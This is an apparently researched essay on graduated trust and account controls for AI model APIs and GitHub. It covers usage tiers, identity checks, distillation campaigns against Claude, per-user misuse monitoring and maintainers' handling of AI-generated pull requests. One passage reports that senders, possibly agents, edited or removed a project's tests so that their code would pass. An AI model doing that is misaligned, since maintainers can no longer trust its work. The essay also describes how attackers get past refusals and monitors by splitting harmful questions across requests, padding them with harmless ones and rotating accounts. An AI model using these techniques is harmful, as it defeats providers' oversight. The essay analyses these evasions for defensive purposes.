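In its investigation, Anthropic used the technical data attached to requests to trace accounts to specific researchers at one laboratory, and matched data from another campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This sharing helps catch attackers who move between services, but it can also spread a mistaken link to companies the customer has never dealt with.

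Platforms can reduce the exposure by storing scrambled versions of card numbers and network addresses that still allow comparison. The scrambling needs a secret key, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and anyone who obtained the list could otherwise try them all. Platforms can also look at identities later. The method in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) first measures whether an outcome, such as a rating, has been distorted, and only then checks which accounts keep appearing in the distorted cases.

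Deleting records sooner also protects users, but it conflicts with the age requirements described earlier. If new accounts must wait 30 days for a permission and the platform deletes sign-up records after 14 days, it can no longer tell that a thousand accounts reaching the required age on the same morning came from the same machine. A platform with a waiting period therefore has to keep some sign-up evidence for at least as long as the wait.

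## Applying the scheme to model APIs

A model provider knows more about its customers than a forum does, because they pay for what they use and it sees everything they ask. It usually deals with an *organisation*, which may be a large company or one person. Each organisation holds one or more *API keys*, secret codes that its programs send with every request to identify the account to bill. Anyone who gets hold of a key can use the model on that account.

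### What moves an organisation up a tier

Providers sort organisations into usage tiers, which limit how fast they can send requests and how much they can spend in a month. Under OpenAI's earlier system, an organisation reached the second tier after paying $50 and waiting seven days from its first payment, and the highest after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. The current paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, depend only on how much credit the organisation has bought in total. As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed no waiting period.

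In mid-2025, Anthropic promoted an organisation to its second tier once it had bought $40 of credit. Deposits and purchases no longer move customers up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company now goes by usage history and "account standing", and may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than the standard ones. According to the same page, customers who buy Claude through AWS move up as they build a history of paid invoices.

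| Tier | How an organisation gets there | Most it can use in a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Be in a country OpenAI serves | $100 |
| OpenAI Build | Buy $5 of credit in total | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | Buy $100 of credit in total | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | Buy $500 of credit in total | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 |
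| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 |

A credit purchase costs an attacker very little if they were going to use the model anyway. MetaFilter keeps its $5 joining fee, but an OpenAI customer who pays $5 gets $5 worth of answers. Someone who opens 10,000 accounts and buys $5 of credit on each gets $50,000 worth of model use for their $50,000. If OpenAI bans an account, they lose only its unused credit.

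The old waiting period probably did more against stolen cards. Within 30 days, a cardholder may notice the charge and the bank may reverse it, before the account qualifies for the largest allowance. Without the wait, a fraudster can buy $500 of credit in an afternoon and qualify for an allowance of $200,000 a month, though they would need more stolen cards to spend that much.

Rate limits are generous even in the lowest tier. An organisation that has bought $5 of credit can send OpenAI's strongest models 5,000 requests a minute. Both companies also limit how quickly traffic can grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a customer already using a million tokens (fragments of text) a minute should increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, the customer would reach the Grow tier's limit of 40 million in about two and a quarter hours. Email providers make new senders increase their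 volume over weeks so that the providers can see how recipients react. A two-hour increase protects the model provider's computers but gives it almost no information about the customer.

OpenAI lists protection against abuse, fair access and load management as reasons for its rate limits, but its example of abuse is somebody flooding the service to overload it. Its tiers therefore seem mainly meant to manage capacity and payment risk. Anthropic says more explicitly that low starting limits help it prevent fraud and abuse. Neither company's tiers depend on what a customer asks the model to do. Separate rules cover dangerous requests, and OpenAI warns that reaching a tier doesn't give an organisation access to every model.

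### Checking who the customer is

In April 2025 OpenAI published plans to require identity verification for some upcoming models, saying it wanted to reduce unsafe use (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). A person had to show a government-issued document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The rule is now stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and may lose access if they try to verify more. Businesses may also have to supply a registration number and documents, which OpenAI can check against official records.

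Anthropic asks for similar evidence when a customer wants certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, plus a registration number for organisations. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic says it uses the checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal duties.

These identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, because each account needs a separate person or business, and they give investigators a name. But they apply only to some models and features. Customers who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had, so an attacker who needs only the other models may never be checked.

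Identity checks can also block customers who would pass every other check. One customer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* had verified a personal account and then could not verify a business account that was older than ChatGPT. A reply suggested using an ID that had not already verified another organisation, or waiting 90 days. The business account's age did not help because verification depended only on the ID.

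### Vetted access to hacking skills

A security flaw has to be found before anyone can fix or exploit it, so a provider can't always tell from a request which the customer intends. Both companies now reserve some of their models' hacking abilities for customers they have checked.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model in May. Individuals must pass a government ID check and, since September 1, have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one return to standard access.

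Anthropic began with an invited group. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave a small number of organisations that secure critical software an early chance to find and fix flaws. Other customers can apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three levels since October:

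| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

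At the middle level, a small testing firm without a recognised industry credential must have been registered as a business for at least a year. It also needs two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The registration date comes from an official register, so a new company cannot pass as an old one. However, an attacker could register several companies at once and wait, as with accounts, or buy an old one. The certificates and client evidence are probably stronger checks because they depend on other people vouching for the firm.

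Anthropic's controls continue after it admits a customer. Unless they have an exemption, enrolled customers must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. Customers who want to serve clients need separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI also gives some accounts less than the normal level of trust. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. OpenAI also monitors more of those users' context,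 according to *Path to Astra* (2026). This applies graduated trust to the content of answers, so the model can help one account and refuse another that sends the same question.

Account history matters here because refusals are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's safeguards). If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an account that made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The true chance may be quite different, because OpenAI has other safeguards and real attempts aren't independent. But ten jailbreak attempts in a row are much better evidence of intent than one, and a provider sees them together only if it looks at the account's history.

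All this slows legitimate security work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first.

### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented attack on a provider's account rules is the copying of Claude through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI accounted for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell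 Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers.

The average is

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

Rate limits barely constrain an account that sends only 670 requests in total. Anthropic's Start tier currently allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, so an account could send all 670 in ten seconds. With 1,000-token answers, the separate output limit would extend this to about 100 seconds. To make a difference, a limit would have to cap lifetime use at a very low level. A cap of 335 exchanges per account would have doubled the number of accounts the laboratories needed, but an honest developer whose coding agent makes 100 requests an hour would reach it in an afternoon.

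The monthly spending cap is tighter but still too loose. Suppose an exchange costs two cents, an invented figure. An account in the Start tier could then make 25,000 exchanges before reaching its $500 cap, and 640 accounts could complete the whole campaign in one month. The laboratories used nearly 40 times as many. If the price is roughly right, they didn't need that many accounts to stay within the limits. The extra accounts more likely replaced ones that Anthropic had banned and spread the work thinly enough to hide it.

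The average also hides large differences. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, which works out at between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges each, compared with roughly 550 for each account used by the other two. A limit that caught Moonshot's accounts would have missed most of the others.

Account-age rules would not have helped much either. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which it could do because its accounts were already open. Patterns across accounts, such as the same narrow kind of request arriving tens of thousands of times, revealed the campaigns. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

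Anthropic responded by building detectors for these patterns. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which attackers had exploited most often. People probably get into such programmes by claiming a status, which is easier to fake than a long payment history.

Stronger identity checks would raise an attacker's costs by an amount that depends on detection. At $200 for a synthetic identity, the price reported earlier, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost $4.8 million, or 30 cents an exchange. If Anthropic had caught nobody, the laboratories could have used 640 accounts for $128,000, less than a cent an exchange. Identity checks become expensive for an attacker only when the provider keeps banning accounts, forcing the attacker to buy more identities.

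A provider can also make each answer less useful for training a copy of its model. Several do this by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that alters the model's wording to make it worse for training. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting those passages made the copied model significantly more accurate than the defence's designers had reported. The paper argues that such a defence can't be judged without stating how many requests the attacker can make. Rate limits and bans help set that number. An attacker with requests to spare can ask the same question several times and keep the best answer.

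Other companies have reported the same problem. Eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently sought to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the campaign in real time, and attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek disguised its requests by sending them through third-party routers, as Libon and colleagues note.

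Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one, a distillation campaign, involved a model in the company's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April, so the campaign probably got past the controls the company had strengthened in February.

These companies have an interest in how people see distillation. Anthropic used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, and its post gives totals without the account records outsiders would need to check the attribution. Computer Weekly points out that developers complaining of theft face the same accusation over their own training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The dispute over training data is more relevant to whether copying a model is wrong than to whether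 account limits can prevent it.

### Judging a customer by all their requests

A provider that judges each request separately can miss misuse, because someone can spread a harmful task over requests that each look innocuous. In one published case, people applying for jobs under false identities used a model at every stage of recruitment. Their request for a cover letter would look the same as an honest applicant's. Per-user monitoring is meant to catch such misuse by judging an account on its requests over time.

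Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well attackers can get around a model's safeguards by spreading a harmful question over several requests. They needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and that a weak model without safeguards can't answer, because otherwise an attacker could just use the weak model. They filtered 4,800 AI-generated candidates down to 50 biology questions. GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of these when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the researchers spread each question over several requests, they got the right answer about half the time.

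They then tested whether software could detect this. The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A standard safety classifier that examined one request at a time scored 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack raised its score to 0.76.

Brown and colleagues first tried to judge whole users by their latest requests, using fewer than 100 per user. An attacker can defeat this by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of view. They therefore kept a *buffer* of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, from histories of 10 to 400 requests. A classifier read the buffer and decided whether the user was harmful. The smaller classifier's score rose from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users, and the score of a larger one, Llama-3-70B,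 rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

A harmless request can push a harmful one out of the buffer only if it looks more suspicious. But as the researchers mixed in more harmless requests, false alarms rose sharply for every classifier they tried. One likely reason is that the longer any user's history gets, the more suspicious the requests in their buffer look. If one harmless request in 20 looks suspicious, an honest customer who has sent 400 will have about 20 that do, and their buffer may look much like an attacker's.

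Tight rate limits would slow this kind of dilution. An attacker who needs 12 harmful requests and hides each among 99 harmless ones has to send 1,200 requests. At 50 requests a day that takes 24 days, during which the provider can review the account again. At the 5,000 requests a minute that OpenAI allows its lowest paid tier, it takes about 14 seconds.

An AUC of 0.86 is also too low for automatic bans. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest users catches about 21% of harmful ones. Among a million customers, 100 of them attackers, the provider would flag about 10,000 honest people and 21 attackers. It could reasonably respond to a flag with stricter refusals or a closer check. The test may have been harder than real life in one respect, because its harmless requests were about similar technical subjects,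 while most real customers ask about something else.

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable account, though they acknowledge that attackers may rotate between several. Their test allowed 12 requests per question. An attacker who spread these over 12 accounts would leave only one suspicious request in each account's buffer. Per-user monitoring therefore depends on account rules that make it hard to use many accounts. If each account needed its own $200 identity, 12 would cost $2,400, which might deter someone with a passing interest but not a well-funded group. A provider that suspects one person is operating several accounts could combine their buffers, so that the 12 requests appear together.

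### Using somebody else's account

An attacker with a stolen API key gets the trust its owner has earned, and the owner pays the bill. In its September report, Anthropic describes intruders, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Account age, payment history and identity checks gave no protection, because the account belonged to a legitimate customer.

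Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. Anthropic's vetted security customers must replace theirs at least every seven days, so a thief with one stolen key would have lost access within a week instead of using it for three. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept such keys for its Defense level, and it already requires customers at the two higher levels to turn them off. A customer can also set a hard spending limit, described in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. If a project normally spends $100 a month and the limit is $200, a thief can spend only slightly more than what remains of the limit before requests start to fail. This stops bulk theft but would hardly affect someone who needs only ten answers.

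Resellers cause a different problem, because many people's requests reach the provider under one name. The reseller that ran more than 20,000 Claude accounts mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. If 20 customers share an account and one is harmful, a per-user monitor registers a single user whose requests are mostly harmless. Some buyers may not know whose model they are using. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software.

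An ordinary chatbot app built on another company's model may also serve 100,000 users through one account with the provider. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects, not for their individual users. It advises developers to cap each user's activity, consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap, and reserve bulk features for trusted customers. In effect, developers have to run their own graduated-trust schemes, and small developers may lack the staff and have little reason to do it well.

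If the provider finds one attacker among those users, closing the developer's account also cuts off everyone else. The provider could instead ask developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user to every request, and then monitor or block only the attacker. But a careless or dishonest developer could make up the identifiers, and the provider would again face Douceur's problem of relying on someone else to say which identities are real.

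### What account controls buy, and the open-weight objection

Account controls make misuse more expensive because a reseller must replace every banned account. The figures above suggest that bans mattered far more to the campaigns against Claude than rate limits did. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what the campaigns paid for their accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how close the price came to stopping them.

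Accounts also leave evidence, which Anthropic used to trace the copying to particular laboratories. Its investigators have since tied other accounts to espionage and extortion groups. Verified customers also leave a legal name. This evidence can help even after the misuse has succeeded, because the provider can warn the victims and tell other companies what to look for.

But account controls do little about misuse that needs only a few answers, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and banned users can return or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that came back after a ban. Another group that OpenAI banned had asked ChatGPT about automating further work with DeepSeek's model.

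The most serious objection is that account limits don't apply to *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has no account to limit, and nobody else sees the requests. Brown and colleagues built their benchmark partly because web searches and freely available models without safeguards could already solve most existing tests of dangerous help. Account rules at a closed provider therefore restrict access only to abilities that open models don't yet have. Distillation may shorten closed models' lead, and Anthropic argues that models copied from Claude this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

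The value of the remaining delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose, for illustration, that open models match a closed one after six months. If the closed model can find software flaws, restricting access for those six months gives defenders time to find and repair many of them, which was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. But if the concern is that it can write convincing letters to trick people out of their savings, defenders have no equivalent repair to make, and the restriction only delays the criminals.

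## Code hosting: limiting contributions from strangers

The *maintainers* of an open-source project, who are often volunteers, know much less about strangers than a model provider knows about its customers. They give the software away, so they take no payments, and they can usually see only a newcomer's username and public record of past work. Most projects on GitHub still let anyone propose a change to their code, called a *pull request*. The maintainers review it and either *merge* it into the code or close it.

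### Quick to send, slow to review

In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, GitHub's Ashley Wolf recalls that contributors once had to join a mailing list, learn its customs, format their change correctly and explain why it mattered. That effort kept out many careless contributions and some good ones. An AI model can now produce a pull request in seconds, but a person still has to understand the change and check it for mistakes.

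Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, published in October, reports from GitHub's annual review that AI agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, over 40% of those opened, compared with 17% in March. The agents' September count was about six times its March level, so the total opened by people and agents must have grown from roughly 108 million to as many as 275 million.

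These totals generally include private projects, where many agents work for the team that owns the code. They show how fast code production is growing, but not how many requests from strangers a volunteer has to read.

A modest increase in requests can overwhelm a project that is already struggling to keep up. Suppose a project receives 50 requests a week and its maintainers can review 40. The backlog grows by 10 a week, or 520 a year. If agents raise requests by 60%, to 80 a week, the backlog grows four times as fast, by 40 a week or 2,080 a year.

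Something similar happened to Godot, a free video game engine. According to the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), the project was already short of reviewers but had been able to ignore this until AI-generated contributions made it worse.

### GitHub's controls

GitHub introduced its oldest control, temporary interaction limits, so that people in a heated discussion could cool down (GitHub, 2017). The limits originally expired after 24 hours but can now last up to six months. While a limit is in force, the people it covers can't comment, report problems or open pull requests.

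GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes three settings. The mildest blocks accounts that are less than 24 hours old and have not contributed before; r/unpopularopinion also imposed a 24-hour wait. A stricter setting admits only people whose code the project has already accepted. The strictest admits only *collaborators*, who have write access, meaning permission to change the code directly.

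Temporary limits don't help much when unwanted contributions keep coming, so in February 2026 GitHub added two permanent settings, described in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*. A project can turn pull requests off, which also hides the existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators. On June 29, GitHub also began letting projects restrict who can open *issues*, the threads where people report problems, to collaborators. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026), Toomore Chiang worries more about this change than about the limits on code, because people who can't program mainly use issues to say what is broken.

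On June 17, GitHub introduced a gentler control that lets a project cap the number of pull requests anyone without write access can have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap can't open another until a maintainer merges or closes one, or they close one themselves. Pull requests that AI agents open for a person count towards that person's cap, so running more agents doesn't raise it. Draft pull requests don't count. Maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted people by adding them to a bypass list, without giving them write access.

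When a cap applies to open requests, the number an account can send over time depends on how quickly maintainers answer. If the cap is three and maintainers reject each request within six hours, an account can send 12 a day. A program could send more by closing its own requests and opening new ones, although each would then be open only briefly.

The cap may help mainly by making well-meaning people choose which of their changes matter most. Mike McQuaid, who leads Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had been sending many pull requests that each needed nearly the same review, and that AI had made this worse. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose these testimonials for its announcement and published no figures comparing backlogs or review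 times before and after the cap.

In August, GitHub began letting organisations set the cap for all their projects in one place (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*). This saves administrators work, but it doesn't change what an outsider can do elsewhere on the site.

Bypass lists take work to maintain, so on October 28 GitHub added automatic exemptions. A project can exempt accounts older than a chosen age, or people who have had a chosen number of pull requests merged there. If a project turns on both rules, an account needs to satisfy only one. Age is usually the easier one for an attacker, since many accounts can age at the same time and shops sell old ones. To qualify through merged pull requests, an attacker has to persuade a maintainer to accept some code, and has to start again at the next project.

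### One account, hundreds of projects

A cap in one project doesn't stop a person from sending pull requests to hundreds of others, as GitHub acknowledges. Suppose 300 projects each allow three open requests. One account can then have 900 open without exceeding any limit. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take 150 hours. Each maintainer sees only three mediocre requests from a stranger and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

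Only GitHub can see an account's activity across all projects. In June it said it was exploring site-wide controls, such as rate limits or trust signals. A single cap would be simple, but it could block someone who finds the same bug in 300 projects and has good reason to send 300 fixes. GitHub could instead count how many of an account's recent pull requests maintainers have rejected. It could then limit an account with 200 rejections out of 210, which is probably wasting maintainers' time, without restricting one with 200 merged fixes.

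Sometimes many people send pull requests at once because someone has encouraged them to. Since 2012, a project called 24 Pull Requests has asked programmers to contribute to open-source software in the weeks before Christmas. In *The Contributor Pledge*, Nesbitt (2026) admits that the maintainers who receive these requests never agreed to this. He changed the site so that users must first accept guidelines, such as sending only changes they have tested. In November he helped launch a public pledge for the rest of the year, which maintainers can ask contributors to sign. Spammers can sign it too, so it can only improve the behaviour of people who already mean well, which GitHub believes is most contributors.

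### Security reports and curl's bounty

Researchers on GitHub can report a security flaw to a project privately, so that maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. Since October, GitHub has capped how many new reports of this kind an account can file in a day, both to any one project and across the site, according to *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). People who reach the cap can still discuss reports they have already filed.

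GitHub hasn't published the numbers. Vaughan-Nichols expects this to annoy serious researchers, who find out only when GitHub refuses a report, but to make no difference to bots.

A project can also set an overall daily limit on reports and exempt trusted researchers from it. If everyone else shares the limit, a spammer can use it up and shut out an honest researcher who has an urgent warning. The exemption protects only people the project already knows. Because a single missed report can leave a serious flaw open, a project should set the limit well above its usual traffic.

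curl, a widely used program for transferring data, changed the incentive instead. Its bug bounty had paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, ended it on January 31, 2026, to stop giving people a reason to invent reports. According to his account, which Chiang summarises, more than 15% of submissions used to be genuine vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. The maintainers had been reading fewer than seven reports to find one real flaw and now had to read more than 20. If each takes two hours to check, that is 40 hours of work instead of 13.

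The average reward was about $1,150, so even a report with a 1% chance of success was worth $11.50 on average to someone who could generate it for a few cents. A limit on reports per account would have reduced how many such reports each account could submit, but ending the bounty removed the financial incentive to submit any.

People can still send curl reports, and some will do it for the credit. But skilled researchers have lost a source of income and may look for flaws elsewhere. By April, Stenberg described AI-assisted security reports as "really good", according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article written with AI. The improvement may be due to better models, or people may have stopped inventing reports because curl no longer pays for them.

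### Admitting contributors by name

Some projects decide who may contribute before they look at any code. The best-known tool for this is Vouch, by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto. It stops newcomers from taking part until a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. Ghostty, a terminal program that Hashimoto created, requires a discussion before accepting outside code.

Vouch is much stronger against a Sybil attack than a cap is. With a cap of three requests per account, a thousand new accounts can open 3,000 requests. With Vouch, an account can't open any until a person has approved it, however long it waits. If only maintainers can vouch, this also avoids the weakness identified in Douceur's analysis, where false identities vouch for more false identities.

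Maintainers still have to decide whom to trust, with little evidence. If 100 strangers apply, a short conversation takes five minutes and a code review takes half an hour, Vouch replaces 50 hours of reviews with about eight hours of conversations, plus reviews for those the maintainer admits. But a language model can hold a polite conversation about a bug. In that case, Vouch helps mostly because the owner of a vouched account risks losing that status, and because the maintainer can withdraw trust from one account instead of rejecting its requests one at a time.

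GitHub points to earlier versions of the idea. Advogato, an early community site for free-software developers, rated members by who had certified them, and the Linux kernel project requires people who pass a change along to sign off on it. Those systems relied on people who knew one another's work. An honest newcomer who knows nobody is at a disadvantage in all of these systems, and GitHub acknowledges that such restrictions can affect first-time contributors most.

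Godot's rule is milder. Since June, people with three or fewer merged pull requests have needed permission before proposing a new feature or a large reorganisation of the code. They can still fix bugs and improve the documentation without permission. These changes are smaller, usually easier to check, and teach newcomers how the project works. As in other forms of graduated trust, contributors need to have earned more trust before making changes that could do more harm, which here means creating more work for reviewers.

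Other projects write rules about AI itself. Open Source Says No, a site that tracks such policies, listed 221 large or important projects on November 20, 2026, according to Chiang. Only 24 ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accept them on conditions, such as that the sender discloses the use of AI or that a person has checked the work. These conditions are hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell whether somebody used AI.

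### What maintainers reject as slop

The best evidence on how maintainers treat unwanted AI contributions comes from Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests whose title or label contained a term such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

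The earliest pull request that maintainers flagged as "slop" dates from July 2024. Maintainers flagged no more than a handful of the requests opened each month until mid-2025, then 62 of those opened in January 2026 and between 327 and 342 of those opened in each month from May to July. Part of the rise may come from wider use of the word "slop". The count is also a minimum, since many projects close such requests without labelling them.

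Of the 1,786 requests, 97.9% were closed without a merge, half of these within about six hours. Projects merged only 11. By contrast, Raskin and colleagues cite a study from before AI coding tools in which projects merged about 85% of pull requests. The high rejection rate is weak evidence that the maintainers were right, because a maintainer who decides to merge a request is unlikely to label it slop.

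The researchers then read the discussions and recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each request. These are some of the most common reasons, along with a few that a program could check. A request can have more than one reason.

| Maintainers' reason | All 76 projects | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
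| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Change was pointless | 92 | 73 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Code failed to build | 42 | 40 |

Raskin and colleagues counted 439 requests that got no explanation, about a quarter of the sample, although they write that most requests got none. Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for AI models) and Click (a toolkit for Python programs), supplied 745 requests, or 42% of the sample, and 339 of the 439 unexplained ones. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason for about one request in ten.

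The study also suggests that a cap on open requests would do little against this kind of slop. Click's 291 flagged requests came from 256 accounts, and Transformers' 454 came from 298. A lifetime limit of one request per account would have stopped 35 of Click's and 156 of Transformers'. A cap on open requests would have stopped fewer, because once a request is rejected, the account can then send another. As with mathematics papers on arXiv, the increase seems to come mostly from many people who each send one or two. Some accounts may share an owner, as the researchers did not try to link them.

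Nobody has checked how many of the 1,074 authors were honest newcomers. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may confuse AI-generated code with the work of inexperienced people. They are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of authors protested, but a beginner whose first contribution is labelled "slop" and disappears within six hours may well leave without arguing.

### Judging the sender or the code

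Maintainers can check who sent a request much faster than they can check what it contains. A bot at Transformers flags requests from new accounts, or from accounts that have copied an unusual number of projects within 24 hours. People normally copy a project before proposing changes to it, so the bot can catch someone sending requests to many projects without analysing the code, even when each request looks acceptable by itself.

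Account age also counts against every beginner and misses anyone who sends slop from an old account. An AI agent's involvement may be no better a sign of quality. Pipeline Mag reports from GitHub's data that in September projects merged about 90% of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of others. But the teams that reviewed these requests probably ran many of the agents themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that a stranger's agent writes good code.

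Automated tests check the code and apply equally to every sender. Stenberg says pull requests have not been a problem for curl, because no person has to look at one until it has passed about 200 automated checks. A program can also detect some of the faults in the table, such as code that doesn't build or has no tests. A sender whose code fails a test learns what to fix, whereas one blocked because their account is too new can only wait.

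Suppose a project receives 200 pull requests a week, half of them from accounts less than a month old. Of these requests, 20 from the new accounts and 50 from the older ones are worth merging. Closing everything from new accounts would save 100 reviews but lose 20 of the 70 good requests. Automated checks that stopped 60% of the 130 bad requests and 10% of the good ones would save 85 reviews and lose seven good requests, some of which the senders would fix and resubmit.

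Checks become less useful as models improve. If agents learn to pass them and only 20% of bad requests fail, the checks save 33 reviews instead of 85. Raskin and colleagues found cases where the sender, or perhaps an agent, had edited or removed a project's automated tests so that the code would pass. Projects should therefore not let a request change the checks that apply to it. Tests also don't show whether a change is worth having. Many of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes, such as that a change was pointless or made no sense, depend on knowing the project's direction.

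Who sends a change can matter regardless of the quality of the code. The Godot Foundation says volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because they are teaching someone who may become a maintainer, which is not the case when they give feedback to a machine. It also wants every change to come from a person who can take responsibility for it and repair it later. On this view, a working change from an unsupervised agent is worth less than the same change from a beginner who will still be there next year. Godot bans autonomous agents, but it can enforce the ban only when it recognises them.

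A sensible compromise is to run automated checks on every request and use the sender's record only to decide the order in which people review those that pass. In the example, 115 requests pass the better checks. If the maintainers have time to review 80, they could start with people whose earlier changes they have merged, but reserve 20 of the reviews for newcomers. Account age would then delay some newcomers' requests instead of closing them unread. The project would still lose some good contributions, because it can't review everything.

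Chiang also suggests increasing the supply of reviewers by counting reviews, and tests that reproduce a bug, as contributions. Newcomers could then earn trust by reducing the queue instead of adding to it. However, a model can generate a plausible review as easily as a plausible change, so someone would have to check each newcomer's first few reviews.

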